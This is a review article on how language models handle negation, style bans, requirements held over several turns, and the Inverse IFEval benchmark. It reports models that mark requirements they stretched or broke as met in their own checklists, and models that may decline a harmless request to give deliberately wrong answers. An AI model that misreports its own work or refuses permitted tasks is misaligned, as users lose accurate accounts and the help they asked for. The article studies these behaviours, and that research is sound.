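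Zhou and colleagues then asked how models get negated prompts right. A model could suppress words that fit the concept being negated, or it could construct a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". They found evidence of both mechanisms. In over 80% of prompts, the middle layers promoted words related to the whole negated phrase, and in over 30% they suppressed words related to the concept being negated. They conclude that construction matters more. However, the comparison may favour construction because far more words relate to "not in Asia" than to "in Asia", and because they used another language model to classify words as related.

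In both accounts, information about "not" first moves to the phrase it modifies, and the model then makes one answer less likely and others more likely. Zhou and colleagues think this process works but a separate shortcut overrides it. Yoon and colleagues attribute the errors to the process itself, which can be too weak or can favour the answer it should exclude.

Their experiments can't show which explanation is right, because an answer's final score is a sum of contributions, and removing support for "frog" can have the same effect as adding opposition to it. Differences between the prompts may also explain some of the disagreement. "Not gas" suggests an alternative, because solids and liquids are the obvious remaining options, whereas "not the capital of Spain" suggests no city in particular. Both explanations are based on experiments with small open models, so they may not hold for GPT-5.6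 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5.

### Is the question fair?

"What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of correct answers, and people rarely have a reason to ask it. In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) discuss Gubelmann and Handschuh's objection to earlier tests of this kind. A factual sentence has only a few correct completions but its negation has a huge number, so judging a model only by its top choice puts it at a disadvantage.

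A model could still answer "Madrid" even if "not" moved most of the probability to correct answers. Suppose "not" reduces the probability of "Madrid" to 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over 20 correct cities. Each of those cities gets 4.5%, so "Madrid" is still the top choice. Yoon and colleagues always took the open models' top choice at each step, so this may explain some of the repetition. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the models tended to favour one alternative. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing two specific answers, and accuracy was still only about 50%.

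The oddness of the questions is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna screen every question for grammar and clarity, but told it not to reject questions for being unusual. As a rough check of comprehension, the screening showed that GPT-5.6 Luna judged the negation clear in every question that stayed in the test. It then ignored the negation in 52% of the questions whose original versions it had answered correctly. The screening instructions explained the purpose of the negated questions, but the test did not, so the model may have inferred that the user meant the ordinary question.

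Models do much better when the prompt says exactly what "not" means. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested this with sets of rules that can support different conclusions depending on how one reads "not". Imagine a benefits office with two rules: a claimant gets housing aid if they do not get rent relief, and rent relief if they do not get housing aid. Either benefit is consistent with the rules. Whether the claimant gets housing aid then depends on the reading:

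- Under a *credulous* reading the answer is yes, because it is true in at least one consistent outcome.
- Under a *sceptical* reading the answer is no, because it isn't true in all of them.
- Under a *well-founded* reading the answer is undefined.
- A program that tries to prove each claim in turn, and treats failure to prove it as "not", never finishes.

When the prompt didn't specify a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shared a default and gave the same answer on all 120 sets of rules. When the prompt specified one of the four readings, both followed it 100% of the time. The best of three open models scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the reading.

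Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes with "not" on these fairly intricate rule problems, yet it repeated its original answer in 40% of the cases that Yoon and colleagues tested. Any of three differences could explain this gap: the rule problems stated how to interpret "not", each had one correct answer, and the models wrote out their reasoning. A general inability to process negation would have caused mistakes on the rule problems too, so it could not be the explanation.

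A single correct answer doesn't guarantee a fair test either. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 mostly open models on yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with words like "probably" and "must". Writing the negation as "not correct" instead of "incorrect" changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. But as the researchers acknowledge, English speakers often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite a yes. A model that says yes may therefore be following ordinary usage.

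Most of the models also tended to answer yes or tended to answer no, regardless of the question. To expose this, Hasan and colleagues scored each model separately on questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no, and used the lower score. A model that always answers yes scores zero, and only nine of the 29 models did better than chance.

### "Should" and "should not"

A fixed lean of this kind also affects the best-known results on negation in questions with practical stakes. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with a statement such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Agreeing with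 "should" and disagreeing with "should not" both counted as endorsing the robbery. The table gives the percentage of responses that counted as endorsements across all the dilemmas.

| Statement | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| They should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

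The rise from 24% to 77% means that the small models disagreed with "should" 76% of the time and with "should not" 77% of the time. They mostly answered "disagree" whatever the statement was. A model that always did so would go from 0% to 100% on this measure without endorsing anything, so the rise doesn't show that telling small models an action is wrong makes them approve of it.

Elkins and Chun checked the measure by having two people read 198 of the responses, including the reasons the models gave. Of the responses that the measure counted as endorsements, 38% did not endorse the action. In most of these, the model gave reasons against the action. The prompt didn't specify what the model was agreeing or disagreeing with, so "disagree" may sometimes have meant disagreement with the robbery. After weighting the sample to represent all the responses, Elkins and Chun estimate that the models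 endorsed the action 34% of the time after "should" and 26% of the time after "should not". Hasan and colleagues cite the 77% and 100% figures as rates at which open models endorse prohibited actions, but the human coding does not support that interpretation.

Some instability remains after these corrections. Small open models that give the same response to opposite statements are of little use as advisers, even if they don't favour robbery. The stated decision contradicted the reasons given for it in 13% of the responses that people read, and in 32% of those from small open models. However, as Elkins and Chun stress, the audit doesn't test whether models obey prohibitions. The models assessed opinions such as "He should not rob the store" rather than following orders such as "Do not delete these files".

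The models also had to give their decision before their reasons, so their explanations could not inform it. Models that reason before answering may be more consistent across wordings. Elkins and Chun found that Grok 4.1's endorsement rate differed between the most and least favourable wordings by an average of 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 with it. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a companion audit of 23 models, they report that reasoning reduced the instability in some cases but not others.

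## Writing without commas, bullet points or dashes

A model that obeys a ban can still do the rest of the task badly. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that Rana also tested. When asked how vaccines work, it gave a 402-word answer with seven numbered steps and bold headings. When the prompt also told it not to use the word "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words. The paragraph obeyed the ban and made sense but left out most of the explanation. A test that only searched for "the" would count it as a success.

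### Eight bans and seven models

The researchers wrote 40 prompts that call for long answers, such as an explanation of gradient descent or a comparison of electric and conventional cars. To each prompt they added one of eight bans:

- commas
- colons
- semicolons
- bullet points and other lists
- the word "the"
- five linking words, including "however" and "therefore"
- commas and colons
- commas and lists

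GPT-4o then compared the answers written with and without the ban side by side, in random order, and rated how comprehensive each was from 1 to 10.

| Model | Change in rating | Unrestricted answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | −37.9% | 99.1% |
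| Qwen2.5 7B | −48.1% | 99.7% |

The percentages measure changes in ratings, not in the amount of information. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's average rating fell from 8.89 to 6.59. The low end of the paper's headline range of 14% to 48% comes from another judge, GPT-4o mini, whose ratings of Mistral fell less.

The models mostly followed the bans, Llama 3.1 8B in 93.7% of its answers and Qwen2.5 7B in 95.6%. The main exception was the ban on colons, which Llama followed in only 65.8% of answers because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:".

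Some loss is expected when commas are banned, because writing without them is awkward. Few sentences need a semicolon, but banning semicolons still lowered Llama's rating by 25.6%, compared with 31.0% for commas, and Qwen2.5's by 41.5%. The researchers propose that instruction tuning ties good answers to a few templates, and that banning a frequent token makes those templates unusable. This could explain the results for commas and lists, but a model could keep its usual template almost intact without semicolons or the word "moreover". Having a style rule at all may have been enough to change the kind of answer some of these models gave.

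### Shorter or emptier?

A short answer can be as informative as a long one if the long one contains padding. To test this, the researchers used eight prompts and three models, and had GPT-4o list the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and check which of them the restricted answer also conveyed, in any wording. On average, the restricted answers conveyed 49.8% of the claims and were 49.0% as long as the unrestricted ones. If the models had cut only padding, the restricted answers should have conveyed far more of the claims.

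The claim count probably overstates the loss, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also differ in some of their claims. When Mistral had to avoid lists, its answers were slightly longer than the originals and GPT-4o rated them almost as comprehensive, but they contained only 59.2% of the original claims. If two comparable answers share roughly that proportion, a survival rate of 50% means that much less than half of the content was lost. Llama's answers without commas even look a little more concise, since they kept 55.0% of the claims at 51.8% of the original length, while its answers without lists kept 59.1% of the claims at 92.5% of the length. Qwen2.5 more clearly lost content, since only 33.9% of its claims survived the ban on commas.

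Human ratings are stronger evidence. Ten people with graduate-level education in science or technology compared 960 pairs of answers from the same three models, without knowing what the researchers had changed. Their ratings for comprehensiveness fell by 17.4% for Mistral, 27.0% for Llama and 46.9% for Qwen2.5. Ratings for coverage, depth and helpfulness fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as those for conciseness and readability, which suggests that the raters were not just reacting to the layout. Including correctness, which fell less, lowers this to about 1.3 to 2.0 times.

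Oddly, the raters also judged the shorter answers to be less concise. This may be partly because their instructions said that a short answer with little in it is empty rather than concise. But raters may also have given the answer they preferred a higher score on every criterion, which would make the separate ratings less independent than they look.

### Ability or planning?

To find out whether the models could have done better, the researchers had each model answer freely and then rewrite its answer under the ban. The table gives the length of the answers to ten prompts as a percentage of the unrestricted length, first for ordinary single-pass writing and then for this two-pass writing.

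| Ban | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 51 → 100 | 46 → 86 | 9 → 40 |
| "The" | 46 → 92 | 57 → 95 | 16 → 79 |
| Both bans, average | 49 → 96 | 52 → 91 | 13 → 59 |

Llama and Mistral could therefore write long answers under these bans, and their short answers are not evidence that they lacked the knowledge or skill. Qwen2.5's rewrite of the vaccine answer had 323 words and kept all seven steps. Qwen2.5 recovered poorly without commas, which may reflect a real limit on its ability.

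The researchers also considered whether long text without commas is so improbable that a model will avoid it. They used the base version of each model to measure the text's perplexity, or how surprising each token is on average. The long rewrites were only 1.15 times as surprising as unrestricted answers for Llama and 1.51 times for Mistral. The figure for Qwen2.5 was 2.54, which fits its weaker recovery. But Qwen2.5's short answers were slightly more surprising than its long rewrites, so a preference for predictable text doesn't explain why it wrote short answers.

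Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models fail at planning, with a ban in the prompt committing the model to a short answer before it starts writing. The model may instead infer that the user wants a short answer. The rewrite prompt included an instruction to stay comprehensive, but the single-pass prompt did not. The recovery could come from having a draft, from that instruction, or from both. Testing a single-pass prompt with both the ban and the instruction would help separate the two effects.

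Evidence from inside the models is also less decisive than it seems. The researchers trained a probe to predict the length of an answer from the model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probe explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length across five models, and tended to do best on the models that lost the most. However, only some of the prompts included a ban. If a ban shortens Qwen2.5's answers by 87%, a probe that merely detects the ban will predict their length well, even if the model has planned nothing.

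The answers' openings are a better sign of an early commitment. In one example, Llama opened its unrestricted answer with a title in bold and its restricted answer with a plain sentence. The researchers then banned only conversational openings, such as "Certainly!" and "Great question!". Qwen2.5's answers shrank from 448 words to 113, and its rating fell by 40.4%. This ban applies only to the first few words, although a person might take the accompanying instruction to "start directly" as a request to be brief. A request to keep a professional tone sounds less like a request for brevity, but it still lowered ratings by 12.6% for Llama and 20.2% for Qwen2.5.

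The base versions of the three models served as a control for instruction tuning. Under the same bans, ratings changed by −8% for Llama, +7% for Qwen2.5 and −11% for Mistral. The researchers conclude that tuning creates the fragility. But the base models' ratings had less room to fall, since even their unrestricted answers averaged only about 6 out of 10. The base models may also have ignored the bans, as GPT-2 ignored the guidelines that Efrat and Levy gave it, in which case the bans would not have lowered their ratings. The published compliance rates cover only tuned models, so they can't rule this out.

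### Why separate scores missed most of the loss

Many evaluations have an AI judge rate one answer at a time. When GPT-4o mini rated Llama's answers this way, the bans lowered the average score by only 3.5%. When it saw answers written with and without the bans side by side, the drop was 23.4%. For the ban on lists, there was no drop when answers were scored separately and a 12.9% drop when they were scored side by side. A 55-word answer about vaccines can be accurate and clear, and a judge who hasn't seen the 402-word version may not notice what is missing.

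Some of the gap comes from the questions put to the judge. The separate score combined four ratings, one of them for clarity, which need not fall when an answer gets shorter. In the side-by-side comparison, the judge had to consider comprehensiveness and use the full scale. Seeing two answers together can also exaggerate the difference between them. The 23.4% measures how far an answer falls short of what the same model could have written, so it is not simply the true loss that separate scoring missed. A separate score is closer to measuring whether the answer is acceptable.

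### Tests on stronger models

The seven models were all small or fairly old. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, using requirements that should not have made the problems harder. For each problem a model had solved, they extracted five features of its solution, such as its length, its method and the words it contained. They then set the same problem again with those features as requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of the problems again, while many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%.

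Part of that drop is chance, because a model that solves a problem once may fail the next time. When Qi and colleagues only reworded maths problems to make them longer, six open models solved 93% to 98% of them again. With the five requirements they solved 87% to 91%, so the requirements lowered each model's rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. This supports the suspicion about semicolons, that a rule can make an answer worse without ruling out anything the model needs.

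Asking for a particular format makes some models' answers worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to answer in formats such as JSON, used to exchange data between programs, and LaTeX, used for scientific documents. Six open models did worse on maths, science and logic problems, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing when the format was only an instruction in the prompt. On open-ended writing, which is closer to the no-commas test, asking for LaTeX lowered the quality scores of Qwen3 32B by 6.8 points and GPT-5 nano by 4.8. Letting these two models reason first did not reduce the losses, but having them write a free draft and then convert it cut the losses to 0.5 and 1.5 points.

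Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a format requirement hurts performance depends on how close a model is to its limits. On hard maths problems, requiring detailed JSON made no real difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its answers ran out of space. The stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of seven answers out of 133. None of these three studies repeated the bans on commas or "the", so it is still unknown how much detail the strongest models lose under those bans.

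### The em dash

The best-known style ban concerns the em dash, a long dash that many readers now take as a sign of AI writing. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) reports that social media users accused Nike of using AI in May 2026 because a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner contained an em dash. For a long time, ChatGPT kept using em dashes even when users told it not to (Engadget, *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*). On November 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT now obeyed the request if users put it in their custom instructions, which apply to all their chats. He called this a "small-but-happy win" in a post reproduced by Digital Trends.

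A few months later, *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) measured compliance by asking models for essays on ten everyday topics. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words. The prompt for the middle row asked for plain paragraphs without headings, lists or bold text. The prompt for the last row also banned em dashes by name.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
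| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Plain paragraphs | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Em dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even under the ban, GPT-4.1 used more em dashes than the average of 3.23 that Freeburg found in eight published essays by people. Those essays varied from 0.33 to 17.12, so em dashes are a poor test of who wrote a text. Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a model can use em dashes heavily by default and still stop completely when asked. GPT-5.4 also used none under the ban, but this is less informative because it rarely used them anyway. Freeburg counted dashes but did not assess the content, so the ban may have made the models' essays worse in other ways.

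Newer models have largely stopped using em dashes. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra uses them 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that Claude Opus 5.5 uses them 99% less often than its predecessor. The prompts in Franzen's comparison did not ask the models to avoid em dashes. A ban on em dashes is therefore hardly an anti-default task for these models any more, and complying with one would be weak evidence that they can resist a habit.

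The company Artificial Analysis compared Claude Fable 5.2 with the previous version on 900 questions, without adding any instructions about style. According to 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), a Chinese news report, em dashes fell from 6.4 per reply to about one in every 20 replies. The replies also became 43% shorter, and their ranking for richness of information fell from the 96th percentile to the 47th. This resembles what happened to the small models under bans, but nothing shows that removing the dashes caused the other changes. Anthropic had presented clearer communication as an improvement in the new version, so it may have wanted shorter replies.

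### Requirements that slip over several turns

A model has to follow a standing request such as "no em dashes" throughout a conversation. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (first titled *Models Recall What They Violate*), Kruthof (2026) tested how well models keep following other kinds of requirements. The test, DriftBench, gives a model one of 38 briefs for a research project, each with five to eight firm requirements, such as a budget or a minimum sample size, and a few forbidden moves. Over the following turns, the user asks for improvements with requests like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation.

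The seven models almost always restated it correctly, but their final proposals often departed from it. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of conversations with both a correct restatement and at least one departure ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

Most of these departures were small. Stretching a single requirement without clearly breaking it was enough to count, and 91.1% of the cases were of this kind under the Opus judge. On average, each model departed from 2.6% to 15.2% of its requirements. Human raters were stricter, finding a clear violation in 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure and in 2 of 26 written in a single turn.

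Forgetting can't explain the departures, because the brief was still in the conversation. A correct restatement therefore shows only that the model could find and copy the requirements, much as GPT-4 could count in base nine but couldn't reliably add in it. The models also failed to notice their own departures. Their final messages usually included a checklist of the requirements, as the prompt asked. In 229 cases the checklist mentioned a requirement that the proposal had stretched or broken, and in 223 of them the model marked it as met.

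Models followed bans more reliably than other requirements. Under pressure, the five commercial models broke 3.6% of bans and 25.7% of resource limits, although the second figure rests on only seven limits. The user's requests may explain the difference, since adding a component tends to use more resources but need not involve a banned method. The proposals stayed closer to the brief when the user wrote only "Continue". *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following, found no decline in compliance over conversations of four to ten turns, and models met requirements from the first turn as often as those from the last. So length alone doesn't seem to cause drift, at least in conversations this short.

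Asking a model to reread the brief helped in some cases. After two reminders, the violation rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3 235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B.

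## Instructions that contradict training conventions: Inverse IFEval

Some prompts attach a requirement to an otherwise ordinary task, such as a ban on commas or a limit on a research budget. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test of whether models follow such requirements. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of requirement, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword at least three times. A short program checks each requirement, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. Scores are now high, with *PrefPO* (2026) reporting 81.3% for GPT-4o and 93.5% for GPT-5.

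Models that score well on IFEval's 25 types of instruction may still fail on new types. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 new types for the benchmark IFBench. One requires two statements for every question in the text. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%, and the researchers conclude that most models are overfitted to IFEval's types. However, they chose the new requirements to be challenging, so the low scores could reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

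One of their training experiments avoids this problem. They rewarded models for meeting requirements such as a maximum number of sentences, and varied only the numbers. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20. Both models took the same test, so its difficulty can't explain the gap.

Training on a wider variety of requirements did carry over, raising an 8-billion-parameter model's IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, though its general chat score fell.

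### Eight conventions reversed

Most of IFBench's requirements are unfamiliar to models but don't contradict their habits. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions that do. It starts from the conventions that annotators follow when they write example responses for instruction tuning: answers are correct, code has comments, and advice comes in lists or paragraphs. It then reverses these conventions to produce eight types of question.

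| Type | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | A sum about a television factory has the answer 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519 |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Explain traffic lights in three sentences containing one, two and three typos |
| Code without comments | 198 | Write a command that exports a database, without comments |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs |
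| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Answer ten easy questions but get only five right |
| Instructional induction | 154 | Two friends run to the end of a 400-metre path at different speeds. How far does each run? |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | After several withdrawn questions about gemstones, say how many sides a triangle has |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Name the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles* according to a passage that credits H. G. Wells |

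Experts wrote the first questions and kept only those that every reviewer approved. Language models then generated more, which experts checked. The final set has 506 questions in English and 506 in Chinese, covering 23 subjects.

Only some of these questions tell the model to do something unusual. Those that ban comments or lists impose a negative constraint. The question about the runners is an altered version of a familiar problem, in which the speeds are irrelevant and both friends run 400 metres. The television question contains no unusual instruction, so the model has to detect unprompted that none of the options is right.

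Most of these answers are too varied for a simple program to check, so Zhang and colleagues used language models as judges. They tested the judges on two answers to each question, comparing their scores with scores verified by human experts. The first judge was right 88% of the time. They raised this to 98% by choosing the best judge for each type, adjusting how much of the question it saw, and adding detailed scoring rules with examples. The 98% may be slightly too high if they used the same answers to choose the judges and to measure their accuracy.

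### Uneven scores

Zhang and colleagues first released the benchmark in September 2025, so the models they tested are now more than a year old. The table gives English scores out of 100 for seven of the 22 models. It leaves out two instruction types, code without comments and counter-conventional formatting, because the published totals only add up if their scores or item counts were swapped.

| Model | Total | Question correction | Typos | Wrong answers | False passage |
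|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.7 | 56.7 | 88.4 | 78.9 | 82.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.7 | 62.6 | 79.1 | 93.9 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5-high | 73.7 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 67.2 | 29.6 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 68.2 | 32.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 54.2 | 5.9 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 40.3 | 34.8 | 35.7 | 21.9 | 51.9 |

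The Qwen3 model without reasoning ranked 5th on IFEval but 15th on Inverse IFEval according to the paper's text, or 13th according to its chart. Written reasoning seems to account for much of the difference between the two Qwen3 models, but they were trained separately, so differences in training may also contribute. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 also did better with reasoning on than off. However, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found both gains and losses from reasoning on ordinary IFEval.

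Question correction was the lowest-scoring type for 15 of the 22 models, and the Qwen3 model with reasoning did much worse on it than the one without. In one published example, Claude 4 Opus solved the problem but still gave a wrong answer. A cup of water weighs 150 grams, or 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water, and the model must give the weight of the empty cup. Claude correctly calculated 75 grams and noticed that this wasn't one of the options. It then chose 45 grams as a reasonable middle value, as if it had to pick one of the options.

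Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to "cognitive inertia", meaning that models keep repeating patterns from their training. Some of their published examples fit this explanation well. GPT-OSS-120B was told not to use bullet points when describing 23 high-protein foods, and it wrote a numbered list. Claude 4 Opus was asked for a car's weight, which the prompt gave as 1,500 kilograms among many other figures. It worked through equations of motion and answered 91 kilograms.

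Other failures have little to do with habit. When Claude 4 Opus was asked to put one, two and three typos respectively in its three sentences about traffic lights, it misspelled words as instructed but put four typos in the third sentence. In another case, it was asked to add the letter "b" to the end of every word and wrote "unifytb". These answers failed because the tasks required precision, and a model with no tendency to spell correctly could have made the same mistakes.

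The benchmark has no control versions that would separate these causes. Comparing ranks on IFEval and Inverse IFEval doesn't separate them either, because the tests differ in questions, scoring and difficulty. Zhang and colleagues also tested no base models, so their results can't show that instruction tuning created the problem.

Annotators' conventions may also differ from a particular model's defaults. *ReFormBench* (2026) addresses this problem for formatting by first recording how each model answers a question without restrictions, then using that answer to decide which features the model must change.

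### Getting easy questions wrong on purpose

Strong models differ most on tasks that ask for deliberately incorrect answers. The questions are easy, such as naming the capital of Japan or multiplying nine by three, so models that fail probably don't lack the knowledge. In English, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.9 and its GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.6.

GPT-OSS-120B may be unable to do the task. To get exactly five of ten answers wrong, a model has to choose which ones, replace each correct answer with a false one, and keep count. Its score of 68.2 on deliberate typos is evidence against this explanation, because those questions also require a model to make a set number of mistakes. But a typo isn't a false statement, and the model may have learned to avoid false statements even when a user asks for them. Developers have good reasons to train models to be truthful, and that training could also affect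 how models respond to harmless requests like this one.

A model may also misunderstand the request. "You can only get 5 of them correct" could be a limit, a prediction or a joke. Scores in the two languages suggest that the wording matters:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 90.3 | 97.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78.9 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 58.4 | 94.6 |
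| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8 | 26.9 |

Qwen3-235B was almost perfect in Chinese, so it could do the task and did not generally refuse to state falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's better overall performance in Chinese reflects its Chinese origin. But both Claude models also did better on this type in Chinese, which makes it more likely that the English wording was less clear. Neither explanation accounts for GPT-OSS-120B, which did worse in Chinese.

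A model could also understand the request and be willing to comply, but fail to check its answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues call this lazy reasoning in *Light-IF*. In their example, the third word of an article's fourth sentence had to be "light" or "lights". Qwen3-32B listed the requirements in its reasoning and wrote that it would reread the article to check them, but never did. A version trained to check its work wrote a draft, counted the words, found that "lights" was the fourth word and rewrote the sentence.

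The published failures don't settle which explanation is right. Doubao Seed 1.6 was told to answer only one of five questions correctly and answered all five correctly, without comment. It could have missed the instruction, or noticed it and still avoided stating falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many models objected, miscounted or simply answered every question correctly.

To test what models can do with more attempts, Zhang and colleagues took 32 answers to every question in the benchmark from each of five models and kept the best. Four of the five then scored close to 90 or higher overall, which the researchers take as a sign that the questions are within the models' ability. Deliberate errors are probably within their ability too. The five models included GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2, which had averaged only 23 and 26 on this type across the two languages, and at least one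 of them must be among the four. Deliberate errors make up 18% of the questions, so a model that reached 90 overall must have succeeded on at least about 45% of them.

However, extra attempts can't show whether a model fails because it is unable to follow an instruction or because it declines to, since they help both a model that tries but usually miscounts and a capable model that usually declines.

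### A test to separate inability from unwillingness

If checking is treated as part of ability, the score on deliberate errors is roughly a product of three probabilities:

score = u × w × a

Here u is the probability that the model understands the request, w the probability that it is willing to comply once it has understood, and a the probability that it succeeds if it tries. A model could score 33% because it is always willing but succeeds a third of the time, or because it is willing a third of the time and succeeds whenever it tries.

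A comprehension check can measure u by asking the model, before it answers, how many of its answers should be false. To measure a, the prompt could tell the model to begin with the sentence "Five of these answers are deliberately wrong." The model would still have to choose five questions, replace the correct answers and keep count, but its reply would no longer mislead anyone, so a model that had merely learned to avoid deceiving people should comply. Suppose a model understands the request every time and scores 90% with the opening sentence but 33% without it. Its willingness in the original task would be about 0.33 / 0.90, or 37%. If it scored about 33% both times, inability would be the better explanation for the low score.

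The opening sentence could also help by reminding the model of its task. To test this, a third version should open with an equally clear reminder that doesn't admit the errors, such as "I have followed the instruction about five answers." Researchers could also read GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, which is visible, unlike o1-preview's. If the reasoning cites a rule against false statements, the model is unwilling, but if it plans five errors and the model produces four, the model has made a mistake.

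A low score could reflect a model's inability to follow these instructions, which would be a limit on its control over its own output, or its unwillingness to follow them, which would be a policy that its developer could change. Some developers might prefer to keep that policy.

### The comparison with IQ tests

Zhang and colleagues compare their instructions to IQ test questions, which can measure intelligence even though people rarely meet them in daily life. On this view, following a strange instruction shows that a model can generalise beyond its training, even if the instruction has no practical use.

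The comparison to IQ tests makes some of the questions seem less practical than they are. Many programmers want code without comments, and office workers routinely answer questions from a supplied passage. The comparison also omits that IQ tests are informative because people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on the others, and their scores partly predict how they do at school and at work. Without those two properties, a test made of odd questions would measure only how well someone answers such questions.

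The published scores can be used to check the first property. Across the 22 models, English scores on instructional induction and mid-turn instruction modification have a correlation of 0.85, so a model that is good at one is usually good at the other. The correlation between question correction and deliberately incorrect answers is 0.03. These figures are rough because many of the models are closely related, but they don't suggest that a single ability underlies all eight types. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, which tested more practical requirements, such as short paragraphs and a consistent tone. They found that compliance depended on the type of requirement, the number of requirements and their position in the list.

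The total score also depends on how many questions of each type the benchmark contains. GPT-OSS-120B ranks eighth in English. It would rank third, ahead of o3-mini, if the questions that ask for deliberately incorrect answers were excluded, and first if it matched o3-mini's score on them. If its low score on these questions comes from unwillingness, the total measures both ability and willingness.

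As for the second property, Zhang and colleagues don't show that the scores predict how well a model handles unusual requests from real users. Practice could weaken any such link. Zhang and colleagues expect suitable training to raise scores substantially, but the IFBench results suggest that a model can improve on the types of instruction it has practised without improving as much on new ones. The same is true of people who rehearse IQ questions, which is one reason testers try to keep those questions secret, whereas Inverse IFEval's are public.

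### Scores of newer models

ByteDance, whose researchers helped write the benchmark, has since published total scores for newer models in its model cards. The table combines the original results with those in ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Original, English / Chinese | Seed1.8 card | Seed2.0 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 / 74.5 | 75.3 | |
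| GPT-5 High | 73.7 / 76.0 | 78.9 | |
| GPT-5.2 High | | | 72.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 80.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | | | 80.9 |
| Seed1.8 | | 80.3 | |
| Seed2.0 Pro | | | 78.9 |

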